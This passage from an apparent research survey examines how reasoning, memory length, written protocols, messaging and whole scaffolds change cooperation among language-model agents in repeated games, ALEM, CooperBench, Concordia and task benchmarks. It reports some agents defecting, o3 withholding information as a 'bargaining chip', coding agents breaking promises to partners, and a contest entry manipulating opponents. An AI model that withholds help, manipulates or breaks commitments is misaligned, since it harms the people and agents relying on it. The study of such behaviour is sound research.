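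These comparisons come from the game in which reasoning did most damage to each model. Across all 28 combinations at eighty rounds, removing reasoning raised cooperation in 17, lowered it in 4 and made no difference in 7. Gemma-3-12B went the other way in the Public Goods Game, from 53.0% with reasoning to zero without. Averaging the published rates over all 28 combinations gives a more moderate picture:

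| Rounds visible | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 52% |
| 2 | 77% | 75% |
| 80 | 50% | 60% |

As memory grows from two to eighty rounds, cooperation falls by 27 points with explicit reasoning and 15 without. Explicit reasoning therefore cannot be the whole cause of the decline, but it seems to make it worse. It also lowers cooperation when agents have no history (top row).

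An earlier experiment with a different model supports that last result. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a one-round public goods game in groups of four. It cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% after 15 steps of reasoning. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained for reasoning also tended to cooperate less in repeated public goods games. They compared different models, which may differ in more than reasoning, whereas Li and Shirado changed only how one model reached its answer.

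The no-reasoning data have two weaknesses. First, OpenAI trained the GPT-OSS models to reason before answering, so an instruction to output only the action may not have stopped them from reasoning. Second, the results for a history length of three differ sharply from those at neighboring lengths. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B contributes in 79.2% of Public Goods decisions at three rounds but never at two or five, and Llama-4-Scout cooperates in 99.3% of Traveler's Dilemma decisions at three but less than 1% at two and five. Both outliers resemble the results with reasoning, which a batch of runs with the wrong prompt would explain.

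### Training on forward-looking reasoning

Liu and colleagues suspected that long histories draw the agents' attention away from the future. They compared counts of words such as "future", "long-term" and "reputation" with counts of words such as "risk", "betray" and "pattern". At eighty rounds, the forward-looking share averaged 0.504 in the immune combinations and 0.340 in the cursed ones. This difference is partly built into the measure, because the forward-looking list also includes phrases about maintaining or continuing cooperation.

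To test causation, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning from the Public Goods Game, selected for their forward-looking content rather than the final move. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After training, cooperation at eighty rounds rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in the Public Goods Game, from 85.3% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the Traveler's Dilemma.

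The result shows that a long history does not force this model to defect. It is less clear that forward-looking reasoning raised cooperation, since 98% of the examples that passed the forward-looking filter ended in cooperation. The model could have learned to cooperate in general, or just to choose the action labeled A0, which was the cooperative choice in three of the four games according to the published prompts. Only the Traveler's Dilemma, where cooperation means A3, provides evidence against the label explanation, and there the trained model was unstable at some memory lengths, with 12–25% of runs collapsing into mutual undercutting. Training also raised cooperation when the history was only two rounds long (from 37.8% to 92.1% in the Trust Game), so it did much more than cancel the effect of a long memory. A control model trained on cooperative but backward-looking reasoning would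 help separate these explanations.

### How far the result extends

Three runs are enough to detect a collapse from 92% to 20%, but not to measure smaller effects. For GPT-OSS-20B in the Public Goods Game with eighty visible rounds, the main results show a rate of 5.2% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A baseline in the unequal-memory experiment appears to use the same configuration, but its rate is 21.2% with a standard deviation of 22.3 points.

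Identical co-players may enlarge the effect. If a model tends to answer one defection with another, two copies of it can keep retaliating against each other, whereas a more forgiving partner might end the cycle. The agents had the same goal of long-run payoff at every history length, so the goal cannot explain the decline, but agents with a different goal might respond differently. The agents also read a complete list of moves, whereas agents in GovSim read selected memories.

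Averages can hide the effect of memory length because many models cooperate almost perfectly in the easier games. Across the seven models, extending memory from two to eighty rounds lowers cooperation by 12 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 35 in the Trust Game. At eighty rounds, Llama-3.3-70B averages 77% cooperation over the four games even though it nearly always defects in one of them.

### Other evidence on memory length

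A follow-up by several of the same researchers supports the main finding with different models. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares three training stages in each of seven open-weight model families: the base model, a version trained on demonstrations, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven games for 200 rounds with either two or forty rounds of history visible, and each setting had five runs. Over the six games with two actions, showing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 8 points in the models trained on demonstrations and 11 points in those trained further.

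These declines are smaller than in the original study, where the same change in history length lowered the average by about 24 points, but they occurred in every trained model. Base models lost only about 1 point on average, and in five of the seven families they cooperated slightly more with the longer history. The curse may therefore come largely from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. However, base models may also respond less to the game in general. When *Coopshift* halved the return on contributions in the public goods game, base models contributed almost as often as before, while the trained models cut back by about 10 points.

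*How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) provides independent support from a commercial model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the study, 100 agents moved around a two-dimensional space and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors. Each agent had a personality profile and could see its neighbors' current strategies. Agents cooperated 89.9% of the time when they had no record of past encounters. With one, two and three past encounters recorded per neighbor, the rate fell to 26.0%, 13.9% and 7.8%, averaged over ten runs for each setting.

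The direction matches *The Memory Curse*, but the range does not, since many of the models in that study cooperated most with one to three rounds of memory. A memory length that is "short" in one game may already be harmful in another. When Hishiki and colleagues assigned no personality, cooperation remained broadly stable, so the same history length could appear harmful or nearly harmless depending on whether the scaffold included a personality.

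In an older experiment, *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) had three models play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that always defected. Llama 2 learned to defect when it was shown the last ten rounds, but drifted back toward cooperating when it was shown the full history. Its higher cooperation score with the full history was not an improvement, because it came from failing to recognize exploitation. The number of rounds shown did not affect Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

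The pattern does not hold in pure coordination either. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), agents had to develop a shared code, and neither side gained from misleading the other. With a large code and no notes, accuracy was 0.50, 0.34, 0.52 and 0.52 when agents could see the last 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds, respectively. Agents that could also keep notes reached 0.94 with a 10-round window. These figures come from a single seed, but they suggest that what agents record can matter more in such a task than how far back they can see.

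There is little evidence about shared resources. *Coopshift* includes a common-pool game in which players choose between low and high extraction, but each round's payoffs depend only on that round's choices, so overuse never shrinks a stock as it does in GovSim. No commons simulation with a depletable stock seems to have varied history length yet. A longer history could reduce cooperation by keeping old breaches of an agreement in view, or increase it by showing agents how quickly the stock declined the last time they took too much.

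## Communication, instructions and role protocols

Many scaffolds tell agents how to work together by assigning roles, setting a message format, or instructing each agent to ask for what it lacks and answer when asked. If an agent had failed to help only because it did not know whom to ask, these instructions let it help, and the higher score reflects an ability it already had. But an agent may also help only because the prompt tells it to, in which case the scaffold has supplied the behavior the benchmark was meant to measure. Most of the evidence comes from coordination tasks rather than social dilemmas.

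### Instructions on how to collaborate

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts two agents in a simulated kitchen. Each agent can reach only some of the ingredients and utensils, only one of them knows the recipe, and they pass items across a shared counter, so they have to talk. The scaffold helps them with prompts that set out the rules, the available actions and the message format, along with memory, a reflection step and error messages that prompt an agent to replace an invalid action.

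With this scaffold, larger models did better. On the easiest of six levels, the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters completed 8% of its attempts, compared with 32% for the 14-billion model, 64% for the 32-billion model and 78% for the 72-billion model. On the two hardest levels, none of the ten models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, completed more than 6%.

Meireles, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents*, used the same kitchen to study how the scaffold affects this trend. When the agents had clear instructions on how to collaborate, performance rose with model size, both in self-play, where the partners run on the same model, and in cross-play, where they run on different ones. Without a scaffold that defined how to collaborate, the agents struggled to develop effective methods themselves, and the trend did not hold.

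The two conditions probably test different abilities. If the prompt contains a method, an agent only has to follow it, which larger models tend to do more reliably. Otherwise, the agent has to invent a method and get its partner to adopt it. A benchmark with detailed instructions could therefore support the claim that larger models collaborate better, while a benchmark without them, in the same kitchen, would not. The better test depends on the intended use, because a company that runs both agents can give them a common protocol, but an agent that has to work with unfamiliar partners may not have one.

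*Zero-shot coordination* means working with a partner without any prior agreement. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents consistently fail at it, even in simplified environments and with both text-based and code-based scaffolds. Most often they "over-coordinate" by relying on an arbitrary convention that the partner may not share. As a remedy, the paper proposes adding a "coordination-friendly definition" to the existing scaffold, which developers can find through automated search. If the definition comes from a search, the improved score depends on the search as well as the model.

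### Messages, notes and reasoning in ALEM

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) removed parts of a scaffold one at a time. Their benchmark, ALEM, is a survival game in which three agents explore, mine, craft tools and fight monsters. Some targets require two or three agents to act on them in the same turn, while others require one agent to start a job and another to finish it within a few turns.

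ALEM reports two main scores. The coordination score is the team's share of the maximum reward for achievements that involve joint action, and the base score is its share of the maximum for everything else. On the Hard setting, GPT-5.4 had a base score of 11.8% and a coordination score of 4.2% (95% interval 2.0–6.6). The much smaller Gemma-4-26B had a base score of 5.9% but a coordination score of 9.5% (7.7–11.3), even though the scaffold could parse only about 62% of its actions. GPT-5.4 leads on total reward, 8.6% to 7.4%, so reporting only the total would have hidden Gemma's higher coordination score.

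The default scaffold builds a new prompt every turn. It includes the rules, the agent's last eight observations and actions, messages from teammates, the agent's private scratchpad, the legal actions, and a description of any visible target that needs more than one agent. If the model's reply contains no valid action, the scaffold prompts it again, and if retries keep failing, the agent does nothing for that turn.

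Tessera and colleagues ran the ablations on the Hard setting with the strongest closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the strongest open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B. They turned reasoning off for Gemma and set it to the lowest available level for Gemini. The table gives the scores in percent, with 95% intervals for the default scaffold.

| Scaffold | Gemini, coordination | Gemini, base | Gemma, coordination | Gemma, base |
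|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 17.5 (13.5–21.5) | 13.8 (11.2–16.6) | 8.8 (6.9–10.9) | 7.3 (5.9–8.9) |
| No communication | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| No scratchpad | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Reduced or no reasoning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Communication matters most. Without it, Gemini's and Gemma's coordination scores both fall by more than half, to well below the default intervals, while their base scores stay inside theirs, so the loss is specific to joint work. Gemini's lead over Gemma in coordination also shrinks from 8.7 points to 1.5, so most of that lead depends on communication. Consistent with this, 36% of Gemini's messages coordinated timing, compared with 22% of Gemma's.

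The evidence for the scratchpad is weaker. Removing it made almost no difference to Gemma's coordination, and Gemini's score without it, 13.1, is only just below the default interval, which comes from ten games. Tessera and colleagues suggest that notes help when an agent uses them to plan. Of Gemini's scratchpad entries, 69% contained an ordered plan, compared with 33% of Gemma's. Most of Gemma's entries were one-line summaries of things the next observation would show anyway.

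Reducing the reasoning lowered all four scores, whereas in the repeated social dilemmas above, explicit reasoning more often lowered cooperation. This difference makes sense because a player in a dilemma can reason its way to a profitable betrayal, while a player in ALEM mostly has to work out where to stand and when to act. But the ablation also shortened Gemini's messages from an average of 132 characters to 53 and its scratchpad entries from 207 to 69, so poorer communication and planning notes may explain part of the loss.

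The message channel is part of the game, while the scratchpad and the request to reason are part of the scaffold. The communication result shows that the agents can use a channel, but not that a prompt with more advice about talking would help as much.

### The rules as part of the prompt

Another experiment tested how much the agents depend on being told about joint action. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.7% on coordination when it had the full rules of Craftax, the game on which ALEM builds, and 8.8% when it also had ALEM's coordination rules and cues about particular targets during play.

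The increase should not count as a change in willingness to cooperate, because an agent that does not know a block of ore needs two miners at once has no reason to wait for a second. Tessera and colleagues added the rules and the cues together, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. The default prompt also goes slightly beyond the rules by giving advice on method, such as approaching a shared target from different sides to avoid hitting one another. Some of the 8.8% may depend on this advice.

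Roles also come partly from the rules and partly from whoever sets up the run. Each ALEM agent is a forager, a miner or a warrior, and on the Hard setting, an agent that tries another role's special actions succeeds only 10% of the time. In mixed teams, the researchers had to choose which model took which role. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0% on coordination with Gemini as the warrior, and 8.6% when all three roles were rotated, making Gemini the miner.

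Both scores are below 11.9%, the average for the same three models when each played with copies of itself. All six mixed teams scored below the equivalent baseline, by 3.3 points on average, although five had higher base scores than expected. Copies of one model may coordinate more easily because they communicate and plan in similar ways. If so, a benchmark that fills every role with the same model will overstate how well that model works with others. Most teams played only ten games, and only one team had its roles reassigned, which is too little data to measure either effect precisely.

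### Automating one side of the exchange

In ALEM, an agent that leaves a teammate waiting at a block of ore may be unwilling to help, or it may have misread the map. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. Ten agents, all running on the same model, work at a fictional company for 20 rounds. At the start, the agents hold 100 pieces of information between them, and a public directory shows who has which pieces. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. Agents can send a piece without penalty, and they keep their own copy.

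The prompt instructs every agent to cooperate and maximize the system's overall revenue. An agent earns money only from the tasks it submits itself, so sharing does not affect its earnings. This is not a social dilemma, because an agent earns nothing extra by defecting. A simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits every finished task completes 204 tasks per run, which serves as the ceiling.

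Yadav and colleagues then automated half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the program requested every missing piece on the agents' behalf and the agents decided whether to send it, so a low score should indicate unwillingness to share. In the other, the program truthfully answered every request and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a low score indicates incompetence. Two further conditions left the exchange to the agents. One added a written protocol to the prompt, and the other paid the sender a $1,000 bonus, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece it shared.

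The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling, averaged over five runs. The last two columns follow from the published task counts.

| Model | Baseline | Automated requests | Automated answers | Written protocol | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
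| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

At baseline, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both appear to cooperate poorly, but the decomposition suggests opposite reasons. Flash reaches 86% of the ceiling when the program makes the requests, so it shares readily but has trouble asking. o3 reaches 95% when answers are automated, so it can ask and submit well, but automating requests doesn't help it. Its written thoughts also suggest that it is unwilling to share. About 39% of them contained language about withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first, including a plan to use one piece as "a great bargaining chip." The sharing bonus nearly tripled its output.

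Yadav and colleagues also class o3-mini as limited by cooperation, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Automating its requests reduced its output from 50% of the ceiling to 17%. If the only problem were an unwillingness to share, automation should have helped or made no difference. o3-mini still answered 76.5% of requests in that condition, but the share of its completed tasks that it submitted fell from 95% to 61%, a drop that withholding information from other agents doesn't explain. Almost none of its thoughts (0.1%) contained the kind of language common in o3's. More likely, the number of requests overwhelmed it, in which case this condition tests the ability to handle many messages as well as the willingness to share.

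### What the protocol and the bonus repaired

The three-line written protocol tells agents to request all the information they need from those who have it, to send information to those who request it, and to submit tasks as soon as they have the information. The first and third lines address competence, while the second prescribes the cooperative act, which agents previously had to infer from the general instruction to cooperate.

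Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models limited by competence, while incentives help those limited by cooperation. The o3 results fit this, since the bonus helped o3 far more than the protocol did. The protocol results for other models fit less well. GPT-5-mini gained the most from the protocol, doubling its output, although it reached 95% of the ceiling with automated answers and so had little trouble asking or submitting. The protocol's line about sending may explain this gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, which had the clearest competence problems, gained only 6 and 4 points of the ceiling. Telling these two models to request everything they needed worked much less well than having a program make the requests.

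The effect of the bonus is also hard to interpret because the bonus changes the game's payoffs as well as the prompt. An agent may share more because sharing now earns a reward, or because the bonus draws attention to an action it had been neglecting. Even with the bonus, o3 completed only half the possible tasks.

A third intervention suggests that the default prompt discouraged some models from helping. The prompt includes a board showing every agent's revenue, which encourages agents to compare themselves with each other even though they are supposed to share a goal. When the researchers removed the board, public system messages and the agents' past private thoughts, GPT-5-mini's output rose by 49% and GPT-4.1-mini's more than doubled. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%, though with a wide margin of error. Because the researchers removed all three components at once, the board may not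 have caused any of these changes.

### Messages between coding agents

Letting agents message each other does not always improve the final result. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gives pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent adds a different feature to its own copy of the same software, and the two features touch overlapping code. The agents can message each other at any time but cannot see each other's work. The benchmark then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

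Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. This solo baseline serves a purpose similar to ALEM's base score. If one agent can do all the work, a lack of programming skill cannot fully explain the pair's failures.

The researchers then removed the messaging tool. None of the five models had done significantly better with it, although agents had spent up to 20% of their steps on communication. Messaging did reduce merge conflicts (edits by the two agents that cannot be combined) for four of the five models, so measuring only conflicts would have made communication appear to improve cooperation.

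Khatua and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agents discussed. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines, which prevented conflicts, but they were worse at agreeing on what the code should do. Two sets of changes can merge cleanly yet rest on incompatible assumptions. In one case, the agents divided up the lines but never discussed the values their code should use. The researchers also reviewed 50 failures manually and attributed 32% to agents that did not do what they had promised and 42% to agents that ignored what their partner had clearly told them.

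This helps explain why communication mattered so much more in ALEM than in CooperBench. In ALEM, a short message such as "hit the iron on the next turn" can settle most of what two agents need to agree on, and each soon sees whether the other has done its part. In CooperBench, an agent has to trust a partner whose work it cannot inspect.

Instructing agents to plan early and to mention specific line numbers and file paths might help them avoid merge conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents also mentioned more line numbers and file paths in conversations without conflicts. These are correlations, so an instruction to plan early might not have the same effect, though the association with early plans held at most levels of difficulty. When Khatua and colleagues tried to optimize the prompts, they obtained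 only marginal improvements.

Evidence from benchmarks that don't measure cooperation suggests that the value of teamwork depends on how well a model performs alone. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* varied the model and the way agents worked together across 260 configurations, while keeping prompts, tools and computing budgets constant. Single-agent performance was the most reliable predictor of whether coordination would help or hurt, and once it passed a certain level, adding agents was unlikely to help. A protocol that improves a weak team may therefore not improve a stronger one.

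### Supplying a fact or prescribing an act

In pure coordination, it may not matter much whether an instruction supplies knowledge or prescribes behavior. The agents share a goal, so an agent that follows a good protocol does what it would have done if it had known how. In a social dilemma, the difference is crucial, because an agent may know how to cooperate and still gain by defecting.

GovSim's universalization sentence, which kept Claude-3 Haiku's agents fishing for twelve months instead of one, is hard to classify. It removes a competence limit by giving agents the safe catch, so they don't have to work it out. The temptation to overfish remains, because one agent can still take 20 tons from a full lake while the others take 10. But agents may also read a sentence about what happens if everyone exceeds a certain amount as a suggestion not to exceed it, in which case it prescribes restraint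 as well.

The rise from one month to twelve cannot separate these effects, but a comparison with two other sentences could. One would state the number neutrally, such as "the lake can lose 50 tons this month and still refill." The other would ask what would happen if everyone took a large catch, without giving a number. If the neutral sentence worked as well as the original, the agents had mainly lacked the calculation. If the question alone worked, the result would be harder to interpret, because the question might prompt a model to do the calculation itself.

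The protocol in Yadav and colleagues' experiment has the same problem, because its three lines went into the prompt together. Leaving out the line about sending would show how much the advice on requesting and submitting achieves alone. Their automated answers avoid the problem because the program does the sharing instead of the agents, so a high score can only come from competent requests and submissions.

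A hint can make a cooperation benchmark more informative about agents' willingness to cooperate. If every agent in GovSim is told the safe limit, ignorance of the limit can no longer explain overuse, so any that remains is better evidence of greed than overuse in the original runs. Restraint is harder to interpret, because an agent that stays within the limit may be cooperating or may just be repeating the number in its prompt.

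## Whole scaffolds compared on the same model

Changing one component at a time shows what that component does, but people who build agents usually choose a complete scaffold, and two scaffolds can differ in prompts, memory, tools and control loop all at once. To measure the effect of that choice, researchers keep the model fixed and swap the whole scaffold. For cooperation, the main evidence comes from the Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024.

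### The Concordia Contest

Twenty-five teams submitted final agents to the contest. Each submission was a scaffolding function, the f in π ≡ LLM(f(o)), and the organizers ran all of them on Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion parameters. They also limited the number of model calls per step so that no team could gain an advantage from using more computation.

The agents played in text-based stories. Smith and colleagues call the rules and dynamics of a story, without its players, a *substrate*. The contest had five:

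- In Pub Coordination, friends want to go out together but prefer different pubs, some of which close unexpectedly.
- In Haggling, fruit merchants negotiate prices over several rounds.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers choose each day between striking and working. If enough of them strike, everyone's wages rise, but a worker who stays on the job keeps earning in the meantime.
- In State Formation, two villages under threat from raiders negotiate an alliance and contribute to a common defense.
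- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

A scenario combines a substrate with background characters written by the organizers, such as naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators. Copies of the submitted agent outnumber the background characters in *resident* mode and are outnumbered by them in *visitor* mode. In the labor story, a resident agent mostly has to organize a strike with copies of itself and keep it going despite a few strikebreakers, while a visitor has to work out what the other workers are already doing and fit in. GovSim, where all five fishermen run on the same model and scaffold, resembles resident mode without background characters.

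The teams had two months to develop their agents on public scenarios, with a public leaderboard. The organizers then tested the final agents on 14 scenarios the teams had not seen, with new background characters.

An agent's score is its own payoff, rescaled from 0 (the lowest possible in that scenario) to 1 (the highest). Smith and colleagues treat this as a measure of cooperation because they designed most of the scenarios so that an agent does well only by finding mutual gains. But a high score reflects a mixture of cooperation and bargaining skill. For example, a merchant who drives a hard bargain earns more than one who splits the difference. Some of the test scenarios also included uncooperative characters or chances to exploit others' mistakes, and one team described its strategy as manipulating opponents by repeating their stated actions in altered form.

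### How far the entries spread

The average score was 0.426, which leaves much room for improvement. Averages for single scenarios varied widely, and one was close to 0.9. Because raw scores from different scenarios are hard to compare, Smith and colleagues ranked the agents mainly by Elo, a rating system from chess that estimates strength from wins and losses.

The ratings ran from 1588 to 1412. On the standard Elo scale, the top entry would be expected to outscore the bottom one about 73% of the time. The baseline, rational_agent, came 16th of 26 with a rating of 1477, and the top entry would be expected to outscore it about 65% of the time. In a separate statistical model that adjusted for the difficulty of each scenario, only five entries were clearly better than the baseline, and most were either indistinguishable from it or significantly worse.

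The ranking depended on how the organizers combined the results and on who was playing. The table shows the five entries with the highest Elo ratings and the baseline. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an entry beats head to head, and Ranked Pairs builds a ranking from the head-to-head results, starting with the most decisive. The last column gives the results when these six agents played one another instead of the organizers' characters.

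| Agent | Elo rank | Copeland rank | Ranked Pairs rank | Elo rank in the final six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 |
| cgcal | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 1 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 | 14 (tied) | 14 | 5 |

The broad order is fairly stable, since all five leading entries stay in the top eight under these three methods and the baseline stays in the middle. Exact ranks vary with the method, and another method, which counts every run as a separate vote, puts cgcal 13th even though it won the final.

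The largest change came with the new partners. Megamind beat all 25 rivals under Copeland's method, but it finished last in the final by Elo, below the baseline. This may be partly noise, because Elo is unreliable when agents are close in strength, and the voting methods put megamind fourth in the final. But a scaffold that suits one set of partners may also do badly with another. Megamind chooses among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, and this could easily work better against the organizers' characters than against other strong entries.

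The order also seems to depend on the kind of scenario, so a contest with more haggling and fewer strikes might have had a different winner. Before the contest, the organizers labeled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behavior each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for it. Persuasion was the main skill separating the leading entries from the baseline, while the lowest-scoring entries were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behavior.

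### What the contest says about scaffolds

Every entry ran on the same model, so the spread must come from the scaffolds or from chance. The contest is therefore good evidence that the choice of a complete scaffold can change how well a given model does in mixed-motive situations. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect is, because an Elo gap describes how often one agent outscores another and can be large even when the payoffs differ only slightly.

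Because the contest used only one model, it also cannot show whether the same scaffolds would help other models. Smith and colleagues attribute many of the failures, including distraction from the task and selfish decisions, to Gemma 2 itself. A scaffold that keeps a small model on task might make little difference to a stronger one, and a scaffold that demands complicated reasoning might help only a stronger one.

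The contest results also don't show which parts of the agents mattered, because the contest did not test them with single parts removed. For example, the entry cgcal looks for common ground between the agents while tracking its own expected profit, and loss_aversion_agent gives each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10, but these two agents also differ in many other ways.

The entries are not a typical sample of scaffolds. The teams were all trying to maximize the same score, and they watched the leaderboard and copied ideas that seemed to work. This could have made their scaffolds more alike than those from unrelated research groups. Several participants also reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the final ones, so they may have tuned their agents too closely to the public ones.

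### Large differences in task benchmarks

Single-agent task benchmarks provide more comparisons across models. They measure competence rather than cooperation, so they can show how much a complete scaffold may matter but not how it affects agents' willingness to cooperate.

In *The Double Measurement Confound*, Zhang and colleagues ran a small comparison of scaffolds on τ-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user and earns a reward if the company's database ends up in the right state. They tested three models on 15 retail tasks with each of the benchmark's four scaffolds. The tool-calling scaffold uses the model's built-in format for calling functions. The few-shot scaffold adds worked examples, the act scaffold accepts actions as plain text, and the react scaffold prompts for written reasoning before each action.

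| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| React | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score moved by 0.267, from ten tasks out of 15 to six. It tied with Sonnet under the act scaffold and came last under react, so the ranking of the models also changed. (How much of a leaderboard's total variance comes from such changes is a separate calculation.)

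These results are weak evidence about any single difference between scaffolds. GPT-4o solved six tasks only with tool-calling and two only with react, a split that chance could easily produce (p = 0.289). When Zhang and colleagues repeated the Sonnet run with the tool-calling scaffold, without changing anything, the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. That rise is half the size of the largest scaffold effect. The more convincing pattern is that react scored lowest with all three models.

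A larger experiment used GAIA, a set of questions that require general assistants to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered hypotheses in advance and ran five models with three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop, which alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all running on the same model. The third wrote a complete plan and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. With each scaffold, each model had three attempts at each of 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions. Of the 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished.

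The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold on Level 2, in percentage points. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's models caused some attempts to fail, so Starace calculated the gaps twice, once counting these attempts as wrong and once excluding them.

| Model | Failed connections counted as wrong | Failed connections excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
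| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Opus, the strongest Claude model in the study, has the largest gap in the last column, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold. Its accuracy was 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. But on Level 1, its gap was only 3 points with the failed connections excluded. GPT-5.5's 4-point gap on Level 1 may not reflect a real effect, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores cannot be negative, so chance alone will usually make it positive.

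The 28-point figure has two further weaknesses. The ReAct scaffold had a full web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus did about equally well with both planning scaffolds, so the difference in tools may explain much of its gap. Excluding runs with failed connections could also have inflated the gap if connections tended to fail on harder questions. These failures mostly affected Opus's runs with the planning scaffolds, about a fifth of which did not finish on Level 2.

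The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, which makes the comparison cleaner. On Level 1, Haiku answered only 22.6% of questions correctly when it wrote a complete plan first, well below its results with either of the other scaffolds. GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% with the same scaffold, its best Level 1 result. How well a scaffold works can therefore depend on the model, even when the tools are held constant.

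The most striking difference comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent has to discover by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The two scaffolds differ mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

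The better score also cost less to achieve, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. More reasoning on each move apparently could not make up for losing the reasoning behind earlier moves.

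An earlier OpenAI model benefited from the same two features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first level. With retained reasoning and compressed conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, and one game is only an illustration, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra also suggest that the two features help.

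### A small difference in coding

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found much smaller differences in success. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, with three open-source coding scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of practical command-line work. They chose the tasks before running any agent, and each combination of model and scaffold attempted every task once.

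| Scaffold | Qwen, tasks passed | MiniMax, tasks passed | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |

With Qwen, the scaffolds scored within 2 percentage points of one another. With MiniMax, Goose scored 8 points below the other two, and the 95% interval for its difference from OpenCode ran from 18 points below to zero. Most of the differences were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Vats and Golev also cite an earlier result for Claude Opus 4.5 on a related benchmark, where two scaffolds scored only 5.7 points apart although one used 65 times as many input tokens as the other.

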